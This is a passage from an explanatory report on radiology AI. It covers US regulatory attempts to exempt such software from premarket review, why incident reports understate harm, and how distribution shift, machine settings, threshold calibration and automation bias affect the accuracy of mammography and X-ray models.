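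Speed is easier to demonstrate. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that rentosertib's developers went from finding the target to naming a preclinical candidate in roughly 18 months. Getting a good drug sooner helps people who would have died waiting for it, and cheaper discovery might make it worthwhile for companies to work on rare diseases. But Bilodeau puts the whole process at up to 15 years. If AI saved three of those 15 years, a drug would arrive a fifth sooner, provided there was trial capacity to test it. Producing candidates faster without improving their quality would also mean more failed trials, with more volunteers in them. In its latest figures, IQVIA found that development times across the industry had lengthened to match the slowest point of the past decade, so any time AI is saving in the laboratory has not yet reduced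 the overall time the industry takes to get drugs to patients.

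## What a clean safety record can and cannot show

Few radiology AI products have gone through a trial like MASAI. People who argue that the rest are safe often point to how few harms have been recorded. Both US attempts since 2021 to have radiology AI declared safe enough to skip premarket review have failed. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made the first in January 2021, relying on counts of incident reports. Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells AI for reading scans, made the second in October 2025, relying on companies' earlier clearances and on monitoring after sale.

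### The 2021 proposal

During the pandemic, the FDA temporarily relaxed its review of many kinds of medical devices. In *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, HHS proposed a permanent exemption for 83 moderate-risk device types and one unclassified type. Its staff had searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device malfunctions, injuries and deaths, for the ten years to November 2020. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report to MAUDE, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

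HHS examined 184 device types and found no reports for 35 of them. These included software that looks for disease on chest X-rays and lung scans, helps diagnose possible cancers and fractures, or performs triage. Medical image analysers, the category for much detection software, had one report, of a malfunction. HHS concluded that none of these products still needed premarket review. It estimated that preparing a submission cost between $100,000 and $4 million, which the exemption would have saved companies.

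The same search turned up 98 reports about five types of medical glove. More than half concerned tears, discolouration or debris, and none involved a death. One came from a user who had spilled boiling nitric acid on a wrist, and HHS saw no sign that the gloves were at fault. Gloves drew more reports than software that helps diagnose cancer, but that doesn't show they are more dangerous, because hospitals use enormous numbers of them and anyone can see a tear.

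HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal in April 2021, under a new administration. They explained in the withdrawal notice (Federal Register, 2021) that adverse-event reports alone cannot show how often a device causes harm. Many events go unreported, the reports contain errors, nobody verifies that the device caused the event, and the database does not record how often people use the device. A low count may only mean that few devices are on the market. Reports also reveal little about whether a device works, since an inaccurate reading can lead to a bad surgical decision without anyone reporting it. HHS had listed most of these limitations in its proposal but proposed the exemptions anyway. It had also left out recalls and had justified 50 of the exemptions solely by the absence of reported deaths, although one of those 50 device types had 52 reported injuries.

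Radiology societies had written to oppose the plan, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. Part of the industry had also opposed it, even though it stood to save money. RAPS's *Device, digital health firms oppose HHS* describes many of the industry comments as critical, with some companies asking for a return to the old rules after the pandemic.

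The FDA has used four factors since 1998 to decide whether a moderate-risk device type can skip review:

- The device type has no significant history of false or misleading claims, or of risks from its inherent characteristics.
- The characteristics that it needs in order to work safely and effectively are well established.
- Users would readily detect a change that affected safety or effectiveness before it did harm, or the change would not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
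- Changes to the device are unlikely to move it into a different regulatory class.

A lack of incident reports is relevant only to the history of risks. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) argues that even a significant history of problems with a device is often impossible to confirm or rule out, because reporting is patchy and good studies after sale are scarce.

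### Why a missed diagnosis rarely becomes a report

Suppose software clears a mammogram showing an early tumour, the radiologist agrees, and the woman receives an all-clear letter. A year later she finds a lump, and a doctor at another hospital diagnoses cancer. For the FDA to learn of the error, somebody has to retrieve the old scan, see that the tumour was visible, find out that AI was used and what it showed, decide that the software contributed to the mistake, and write a report. Her new doctor is busy treating the cancer and has little reason to do any of this.

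A missed cancer also doesn't necessarily mean the software malfunctioned. A product with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten when it works as its maker promised, so even a conscientious hospital might see nothing to report.

Radiologists rarely report the software errors they catch. The American College of Radiology (2026) told the FDA that a disagreement with the software seldom seems serious enough for radiologists to interrupt their work, so they write the correct finding in the patient's report and move on. Adverse event reporting is poor for medical devices in general, and *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* attributes this to staff who do not connect the harm with the device, do not know how to report it, or work where reporting is uncommon. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions whether MAUDE can capture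 problems particular to AI at all.

The MASAI researchers could count interval cancers because they followed up the participants after screening. A hospital that waits for complaints doesn't have this count, and its incident record might look just as clean if the number of interval cancers doubled.

### The rule of three

A record with no reported harms does put some limit on the risk, and statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to calculate it. Assume that each use of a product has the same small chance p of harming a patient, independently of every other use. The chance of n uses without any harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest plausible value of p is the one at which a harmless run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

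(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

If a product has been used n times with no reported harm, the 95% upper bound on p, the chance that a given use causes harm, is about 3/n. This assumes that people report every harm. If they report only a share r of harms, the chance that a given use leads to a report is rp, so the upper bound rises to about 3/(rn). For a product with 30,000 uses and no reports, the bound is about 1 in 10,000 if people report every harm, and 1 in 500 if they report 5%.

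| Uses with no reported harm | All harms reported | 5% reported | 0.1% reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

At 1 in 500, as many as 60 of the 30,000 patients could have been harmed without a single report. That rate is low, but so is the rate of benefit from screening. AI-supported reading in MASAI found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, while 1 in 500 is 20 harms per 10,000. With 5% reporting, a clean record over 30,000 uses therefore could not rule out a serious harm more common than the benefit. With full reporting, the bound would be 1 harm per 10,000, well below the benefit.

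The 5% figure is illustrative, and the real share must depend on the type of harm. It could be high when a device visibly fails during an operation and close to zero when software misses a tumour. A clean record can be good evidence against obvious failures but almost no evidence about missed diagnoses, even for the same product.

HHS could not have calculated the bound for any of its 35 device types, because MAUDE doesn't include how many times the devices were used or what share of harms was reported. The assumption that uses are independent also favors AI. If software fails on images from one make of scanner, 30,000 uses on other scanners would produce a clean record without revealing that failure.

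### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai asked for less than HHS had proposed. Its petition covered six product codes (the FDA's labels for narrow categories of device), all for software that detects, diagnoses or triages. All six had been on the 2021 list, and Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the company presented its plan as building on a solution from the first Trump administration. To qualify, a company would need an earlier 510(k) clearance for a related product. It would also have to monitor how its software performed in hospitals and supply it only to sites that trained their users. *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* (2025) adds that the FDA would keep its powers over audits, complaints and recalls.

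The company's main argument was about delayed access. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai's response to the denial, describes software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, and says that patients in the United States are still waiting for tools already in routine use elsewhere. It cites a projected American shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. Other vendors made similar points in comments quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Quibim said that American rules push companies to seek clearance for one finding at a time, although a radiologist has to consider the whole image. Lunit argued that repeating the review for every minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety and delays patients'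 access.

These companies would profit from an exemption, but delay can do harm too. That harm is at least as hard to see as the harm from bad software, because nobody files an incident report about a lung cancer that an uncleared product would have caught. Monitoring in hospitals could also produce better evidence than a review before sale, since it would cover the patients and machines the software is used with. The argument is weakest on the harm from delay, which depends on how much the delayed products help patients. Their availability in Britain or Australia does not establish that.

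The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Under the rule set out in its Federal Register notice (2025), the petition would have been approved automatically if the agency had not answered within 180 days. *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the agency applied all four factors and found that the devices still present meaningful risks, that the characteristics needed for safe performance are not yet well established across all uses, and that changes could affect a device's safety, effectiveness or classification.

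Much of the argument was about whether a company with one clearance can be trusted to test its next product. The FDA said it could not assume so, because the data, the clinical expertise and the method of establishing the right answer differ from one use to another. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, by Carey, reports the agency's supporting evidence. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every submission that it eventually cleared under one product code, each time partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or results. Many of the companies already had a cleared product of a similar kind.

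Harrison.ai reads the same figure as a sign that the FDA is asking for the wrong evidence. Both readings are possible, since all of those products eventually reached the market. Harrison.ai has a point if companies merely supplied missing paperwork during the hold, but the review was protecting patients if they corrected faults or dropped claims they could not support. To tell which happened, we would need to know, among other things, how often companies narrow their products in response to the FDA's questions, and Harrison.ai itself says the FDA does not systematically track this.

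### Would users notice a harmful change?

According to the petition, radiologists would easily detect harmful changes in the software by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that a radiologist often does not know a patient's true condition until after a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the software's flag was right.

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 40 of them from women with cancer, using software with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The software flags 36 of the cancers and 496 healthy women, or 532 flags in total. If an update reduces its sensitivity to 80%, it will flag 32 cancers, and the total will fall to 528. Nobody would notice four missing flags in a year. The radiologist might still find those four cancers unaided, but experiments on readers given wrong advice, which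 a later section covers, suggest that this safeguard is unreliable.

A company monitoring hundreds of hospitals could detect the change if someone followed up with patients to learn who had cancer. By then, some women would already have received a false all-clear. Such monitoring can limit how long a fault lasts, but it doesn't meet the FDA's test, which requires users to detect the change before it causes harm. The FDA also objected that companies would decide for themselves what monitoring was sufficient, and that the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate their plans.

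The FDA recommended predetermined change control plans as an alternative, in which a company describes planned updates in advance for the agency to review. These plans would address Lunit's complaint about minor updates fairly well, but Harrison.ai says they don't address the evidence required for software that checks for many findings at once. Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone instead of studies of radiologists using it. That would lower the level of evidence, and the older mammography software did badly in ordinary clinics even after good results in studies with radiologists.

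### The public comments

The FDA received more than 45 comments, and Carey reports that a majority opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) agreed that the current system has problems but rejected the exemption, warning that failures of radiology AI "may be silent". It also considered the systems for monitoring AI after sale too underdeveloped to replace a review. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, argued that the current process filters out algorithms that could harm patients. The Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging "forcefully" opposed the petition. One vendor, RevealDx, had just obtained its own clearance and wanted the FDA to reject the petition entirely.

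Lunit and Quibim supported the exemption, though Quibim also wanted mandatory transparency and user training. The American College of Radiology took a middle position and listed changes it would want if the FDA granted the exemption. Companies would have to join an independent national registry that compares performance between hospitals, and publish a summary of each product. A clearance for software that reads flat chest X-rays would not exempt software for three-dimensional chest scans. The college feared that companies might otherwise get an easy clearance just to exempt more difficult software. Its members also worried that hospitals would have to check products unpaid, and that small practices could not do this work.

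### What recalls add

A recall means someone identified a problem with a product and the company acted on it. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices, or 4.8%. Half of the recalls came within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Most recalls involved radiology, but so did most authorisations, so these figures don't show that radiology is worse than other fields.

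The 4.8% recall rate is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. It will probably rise as newer devices spend longer on the market. Recalls also vary greatly in seriousness, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that few AI devices had been formally withdrawn. *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*, a Tom's Hardware article on a Reuters investigation, puts the recall rate for medical AI at twice the baseline. That could mean that AI devices have more faults, or that companies find and fix software faults more readily than mechanical ones.

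The link between recalls and missing clinical evidence is more useful to a buyer. Windecker and colleagues found reported studies of clinical performance for only 13 of the 43 recalled devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined whether recalls were associated with a lack of clinical validation in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The later *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* identified missing information on clinical studies as one of the strongest factors associated with a higher risk of recall. Testing may catch faults before sale, or careful companies may be better at both testing and design. In either case, a buyer who finds no clinical study has reason to be wary, even if the product has no recorded incidents.

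### When the reports pile up

Incident reports are just as hard to interpret when there are many. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* investigated TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to it in 2021. According to Babel's *Medical device manufacturers are actively integrating AI into their devices*, the investigation found seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the device's three years on the market before the change, and about 100 reports afterwards.

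Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit claims that the product was "arguably safer" before the change. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal connection.

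The company is right about what a report can prove. FDA device reports may be incomplete and are not meant to determine causes. The increase from 8 to 100 is also in the number of reports, not the rate. If surgeons used the system five times as much after the change and were two and a half times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise from 8 to 100 with no change in the risk to each patient. These multipliers are hypothetical, but without the real ones nobody can calculate how much of the increase came from the AI.

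None of this rules out a fault in the product. A twelvefold increase after a major change to the software is a good reason to investigate, and the companies involved are best placed to do so. They could publish the number of operations before and after the change, and compare the instrument positions the system displayed with the true ones in the operations that went wrong. The FDA could demand the same information, but it has fewer people to analyse it. According to Tom's Hardware, 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA division that deals with imaging and diagnostic software have left or lost their jobs.

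## Does the system stay accurate in other hospitals and on other machines?

The jump in reports about TruDi followed a change to the product. An image reader's accuracy can also change while its code stays the same, because of distribution shift. A hospital may treat different patients from those in the training data, use different machines, or see the disease more or less often.

In a shift in patients, bodies or diseases look different from the ones the software learned from. A fracture detector that does well on young adults might mistake the worn bones of 80-year-olds for breaks. A shift in equipment changes the picture even when the patient is the same. X-ray machines differ in their detectors and doses, and each processes the raw picture, sharpening it and adjusting its contrast, before a radiologist sees it.

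A shift in prevalence, meaning how common the disease is, changes what a flag means, as the earlier example of the screening clinic and the emergency department showed. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by nine:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

If 10% of patients have the disease, the odds before the scan are 1:9. A flag raises them to 9:9, so half of flagged patients are ill. At the screening clinic's prevalence of 1%, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, which gives the earlier figure of about one in twelve, or 8%. Among patients the software clears, about 0.1% are ill at the lower prevalence and 1.2% at the higher one. A hospital that moves a tool from a screening clinic to its emergency department therefore gets more reliable flags but less reliable all-clears.

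Staff can use this calculation to adjust for a known change in prevalence. Changes in patients and equipment are harder to handle because they can alter the sensitivity and specificity themselves, and nobody can work out the new values without local data.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet, the pneumonia model mentioned earlier, and trained it on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

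The higher figure somewhat overstated how well the program detected pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of all the pneumonia cases. A program that ignored the lungs and scored every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have had an AUC of 0.861. The researchers also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from both places. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), mentions one clue, the metal markers that distinguish left from right, which often differed by site. When the pneumonia model was tested on each hospital's X-rays separately, so that recognising the hospital was no help, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

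Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both institutions had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the model's results on home data improved, but its results in Indiana did not.

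Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a clue that predicts the answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Training a model for a single hospital doesn't necessarily prevent it. If the intensive care unit has its own scanner, for instance, a model could learn that images from that scanner usually show sicker patients.

During the pandemic, many teams built models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that recent models of this kind relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The models looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. The researchers blamed the way developers had gathered the data. If the COVID-19 X-rays come from one collection and the rest from another, a model can score well just by telling the collections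 apart.

They also warned that testing a model on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts. If the training hospital and the test hospital both X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model that has learned to recognise portable X-rays will do well in both, and will fail only at a hospital that uses its machines differently.

Newer work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to detect specific shortcuts in a dataset. The models showed that image sharpness and contrast could be used to predict the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection from computer scientists, but detected no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method can only find shortcuts that somebody thought to look for, and some are hard to anticipate. *Assessing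 the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes research showing that AI can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and that models that rely on such demographic cues do worse in new settings.

### A threshold that would have recalled half the women

Equipment can make an AI system less accurate even when the system has learned to recognise the disease. Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial mammography product, on past scans of 55,916 women from the breast screening service in north-east Scotland. Mia met European Union requirements, and its training data included images from Hologic machines, the make used by the service. But nobody had evaluated Mia on the Hologic model of the service's five machines.

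Mia would have recalled nearly half of the women at the threshold the vendor supplied. The table shows results for the 45,444 women whose scans the team had not used to adjust the threshold. Screening had found cancers in 303 of them.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate | Women recalled per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at the vendor's threshold | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% | 74 |
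| AI after local calibration | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% | 21 |
| First radiologist | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% | 9 |

Mia ranked the scans well, with an AUC of 0.95, but its threshold was wrong for these machines. A hospital that chose the product on its AUC would have had no warning of this, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

To correct this, the team gave the vendor 16,204 of the scans, and the vendor raised the threshold from 0.11 to 0.29. This revealed that on four of the five machines, the AI's recall rate had jumped on the date the mammography machine's own software was upgraded, which was different for each machine. Before the upgrade, the AI would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women in a given month, and afterwards between 24% and 39%. Nobody had changed the AI, and the upgrade did not make the first radiologist any less accurate. The vendor had to set two thresholds,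 0.27 for scans from before the upgrade and 0.43 for later ones, to bring the overall recall rate down to 13.0%.

With the local thresholds, the AI would have missed 21 more cancers than with the vendor's original threshold but raised about 16,000 fewer false alarms, or some 760 for each extra cancer missed, a trade most people would accept. The calibrated AI would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers. But its recall rate was still above the 9% that British standards allow when two people read each scan, and the researchers concluded it would work best alongside a human reader. They used old scans, so no woman was recalled because of a bad threshold. They also tested only one version of one product, in one region with a mostly White population.

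### How much the machines vary

Scotland's upgrade was not unusual. For *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026), Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues collected the settings of 498 machines across the United Kingdom in 2023 and early 2024. They found seven models, each with two to seven versions of the manufacturer's software and several image-processing settings in use. One screening unit appeared to have a setting of its own. On Siemens machines, the X-ray dose ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard level.

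The settings also change over time. In 14 years of records for 26 Hologic machines, Mackenzie and colleagues found between two and six software versions in use at once. Some versions lasted only a year or two, while one was still in use after a decade. They link the Scottish jump to an upgrade that included a higher dose for thinner breasts and an optional change to how the edge of the breast appears. The upgrade altered image sharpness in a way people could hardly see. Manufacturers usually publish upgrade notes, but these are not always complete, and nobody knows which features of an image a given AI product responds to.

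The audit did not run any AI, so it doesn't establish how many of these differences matter. But it shows that "tested on Hologic machines" is too vague to reassure a hospital, which needs to know the machine model, software version and processing settings.

### Setting a threshold in working clinics

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report trying to manage the problem while clinics were running. They first tested Google's mammography system on older scans of 115,973 women from five British services. It found more cancers than the first radiologist and recalled slightly more women (6.5% compared with 5.5%). But it recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the Hologic model that had caused trouble in Scotland, and 6.3% of those scanned on an older Hologic model.

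The team then connected the system to 12 screening sites run by two London services for about two months in the winter of 2023–24. The AI read new scans within minutes, but its results did not affect anyone's care. The researchers used scans from around 2016 to set the first thresholds and planned to review those thresholds after two weeks. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first radiologist's.

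| | AI, first two weeks | First radiologist | AI, after adjustment | First radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

One service barely met the target after the adjustment, and the other missed it by a wide margin. As in Scotland, the AI ranked scans well, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and new scans. Kelly and colleagues attribute the bad thresholds to changes during the eight years between the two sets of scans, when services bought new machines, radiologists' specificity rose, and the mix of women changed.

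The recall rate was only a stand-in for accuracy, because the women's outcomes were not yet known. The live test included just 73 cancers and ended long before interval cancers could appear. It showed that a team can quickly lower an excessive recall rate, but not how many cancers the higher thresholds would miss.

In these British tests, the AI flagged too many scans, which any clinic would have noticed. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI in Switzerland flagged too few. The researchers ran a commercial product on 22,673 past mammograms from three types of machine, using the single threshold that worked best overall. It flagged 23.5% of the Siemens scans but only 5.0% of the Philips scans. On the Philips scans, it caught 65.7% of cancers, while radiologists had caught 94.3%. According to the vendor, most of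 the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

A clinic that tracked only false alarms would have thought the AI was doing especially well on the Philips machines. Giving each type of machine its own threshold raised sensitivity on the Philips scans to 77.1%, still so low that Blum and colleagues suggest withdrawing AI from some machines. The Philips scans included only 35 cancers, so these percentages are rough. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same scans they tested them on, which makes the adjusted results look better than they would be on new patients.

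Other products have worked well on different machines. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports a simulation on 275,900 mammograms in which an AI replaced one of two readers. The AI and the remaining reader were together at least non-inferior to two people for every manufacturer and site in the study. At a site with IMS Giotto machines, for example, the recall rate fell from 9.2% to 7.8% and sensitivity from 88.8% to 87.5%. The human reader may have made up for some of the AI's mistakes, but many screening services would also pair the AI with a human reader.

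### The usual loss of accuracy

Most AI image readers do somewhat worse in new hospitals, and a minority do much worse. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison of performance on home and outside data. Performance fell by 6% on average, and in 78% of the studies it fell by 10% or less. The changes ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction. Suleman and colleagues cite another review, of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and AUC fell by at least 0.10 for nearly a quarter.

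Suleman and colleagues reviewed CT and MRI studies and found a median fall in AUC of only about 0.03, but specificity sometimes fell much further. When researchers tested one program for detecting broken necks on older trauma patients, its sensitivity stayed about the same but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%, which means five times as many false alarms among patients without a fracture.

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested several models from Duke University on images from two outside sources. The average AUC for predicting whether a mass was cancerous fell by 0.12, although the samples were small and the confidence intervals overlapped. One of the models could show which parts of an image it had used. On the outside images, it still used the mass and its edges, as its designers intended, rather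 than relying on shortcuts, but it was much worse at classifying those edges.

These averages come from an unusual group of studies. Only 31% of those in *Radiology artificial intelligence* had any external validation, and Suleman and colleagues could use only six of the 342 records they found. Developers who expect their model to fail elsewhere have little reason to test it there, or to publish the result if they do, which would make the typical loss look too small. But many of the models were research prototypes, and commercial products may hold their accuracy better in new hospitals. A fall in AUC can also mean that the second hospital's cases were harder, and radiologists would have done worse on those too.

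For a hospital deciding whether to buy, the variation in accuracy between settings matters more than the average. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of AI reading mammograms alone, with 1.2 million examinations. The pooled AUC was 0.890, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.858 to 0.915, which describes the uncertainty about the average. The prediction interval, which describes where the result in a new setting would probably fall, was wider, from 0.731 to 0.960. The software could therefore be excellent or mediocre in any one screening programme, and Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that each programme has to test it locally.

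### Accuracy for different groups of patients

A good average can hide worse results for some patients, such as women with dense breasts. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a study of 200,000 examinations with a newer version of Transpara, the product used in the MASAI trial. Its AUC was 0.955 for women with the least dense breasts and 0.857 for those with the densest. A clinic whose patients have denser breasts than those in a published study should therefore expect worse results than the study reported. The lower AUC doesn't show that women with dense breasts would be better off without the AI, because dense tissue also hides tumours from radiologists.

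The evidence on ethnicity is thinner. Healthcare in Europe quotes Derek Nguyen, a radiologist at Duke, as saying the FDA does not require diverse data for validation. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disadvantage for any ethnic or income group, but their mixed-ethnicity group included only 21 women with cancer. They also excluded women without cancer who had not returned for a later screening, some of whom may have been poor or badly served by the health system.

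Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. A service that screens 25,000 women a year, 2% of whom belong to a minority group, would need at least 20 years to collect enough examinations from that group, and would have replaced all of its machines by then. Most hospitals therefore can't test for fairness on their own and will have to pool their data.

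### Can monitoring catch the problem?

Vendors often reply that hospitals can monitor the software and correct it when accuracy falls. This works well for some failures. If a service screens 1,000 women a week and the AI flags about 5% of them, the weekly count of flagged women would vary by chance between roughly 36 and 64. A threefold rise like the one in Scotland would therefore be obvious within a week.

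A single radiologist would not notice a loss of sensitivity, and it is hard to detect even across a whole service. If the AI normally flags eight cancers a week, the count will often vary by three in either direction by chance. A fault that made it miss one in ten of those cancers would reduce the average to 7.2, and the service would need about a year of data to distinguish that drop from chance. Even then, it would have to assume that cancer had not become rarer among its patients. Interval cancers are better evidence, but in Britain, where women are screened every three years, they can take up to three years to appear, which is too late to meet the FDA's test for harmful changes.

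Some monitoring systems avoid the wait by checking whether new images look different from the old ones. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested this on a model that detects tumours in tissue images. It compared images from three reference hospitals with images from two new hospitals that used different scanners. Every measure of change triggered an alert at both new hospitals, but the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other. By one measure, the images from the hospital with no loss differed from the reference images about twice as much as those from the hospital where AUC fell.

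The effect also depends on the model. *The impact of updated imaging software* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) examined an upgrade to ultrasound machines that measure the stiffness of breast lumps. On the same 385 patients, the upgrade improved the accuracy of two models and reduced that of a third, whose AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.847. An alarm about changed images is a good reason to investigate, but a hospital can't learn from it whether its AI has become better or worse.

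Guan and Zhou had more success with the model's confidence. At the site where accuracy collapsed, the model's scores clustered around 0.5, as if it could no longer distinguish tumour from healthy tissue. A hospital could use this signal immediately because it doesn't require outcome data. But the result comes from one model at two new sites, and the signal would miss a model that was confidently wrong, as one relying on a shortcut might be.

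Asking doctors whether they agree with the AI has a different weakness. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system installed at six Canadian hospitals. At one of them, doctors rated only 15% of the results, and 78% of those ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues caution against treating agreement as a measure of accuracy, because doctors were more likely to review results that the AI had flagged or that they disagreed with. A tumour that both the AI and the doctor missed would also count as agreement.

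### What a hospital should check

Before installing a product, a hospital should ask the vendor for results from the machine models the hospital uses, with the same software version and processing settings. It should then run the product on its own recent scans from patients whose outcomes it knows, including those whose cancers radiologists missed. If the product's scores differ between types of machine, each type needs its own threshold. The hospital should set some scans aside to test the thresholds, because a threshold tends to perform better on the scans used to choose it.

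Many hospitals will not have enough data for this. The Scottish calibration began with 200 confirmed cancers. At the local rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 women, a service that screens 10,000 women a year would need two and a half years to find that many. The Aberdeen researchers recommend national datasets and a national framework for setting thresholds, which would also spare small services from hiring specialists.

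The next step is to run the AI silently on new patients, as the London services did, so that staff can compare its results with the radiologists' before it affects anyone's care. Kadoury and colleagues require this for every model on their platform. Their audit before clinical use also found missing files and a label that named the wrong type of scan, faults unrelated to a model's accuracy in its published study.

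After installation, the hospital should record the versions of the AI and the machine's software that produced each score. It should track the share of scans flagged on each machine and investigate a fall as seriously as a rise. An upgrade to a scanner needs the same caution as an upgrade to the AI. Where possible, the hospital should upgrade one machine first and compare its scores with those from the others, because Mackenzie and colleagues warn that some upgrades can't be reversed. Radiologists should also reread a random sample of the scans that the AI cleared, and once a year someone should check the AI's scores against the cancer registry to find the patients the AI missed.

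## What happens when the AI is wrong and a person is checking it?

Even a well-tested product will sometimes be wrong, so a doctor usually reviews its output to catch errors. This works only if the doctor can get the case right unaided and still does after seeing the AI's answer. Automation bias threatens the second condition. A radiologist may follow a wrong suggestion, such as a mark on healthy tissue, or overlook a tumour because the AI did not mark it. In experiments so far, experienced radiologists have resisted false alarms fairly well but have often missed cancers that the AI also missed.

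### Following a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on this problem. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, part of a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The screen showed a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI, but the researchers had simulated the system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

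| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

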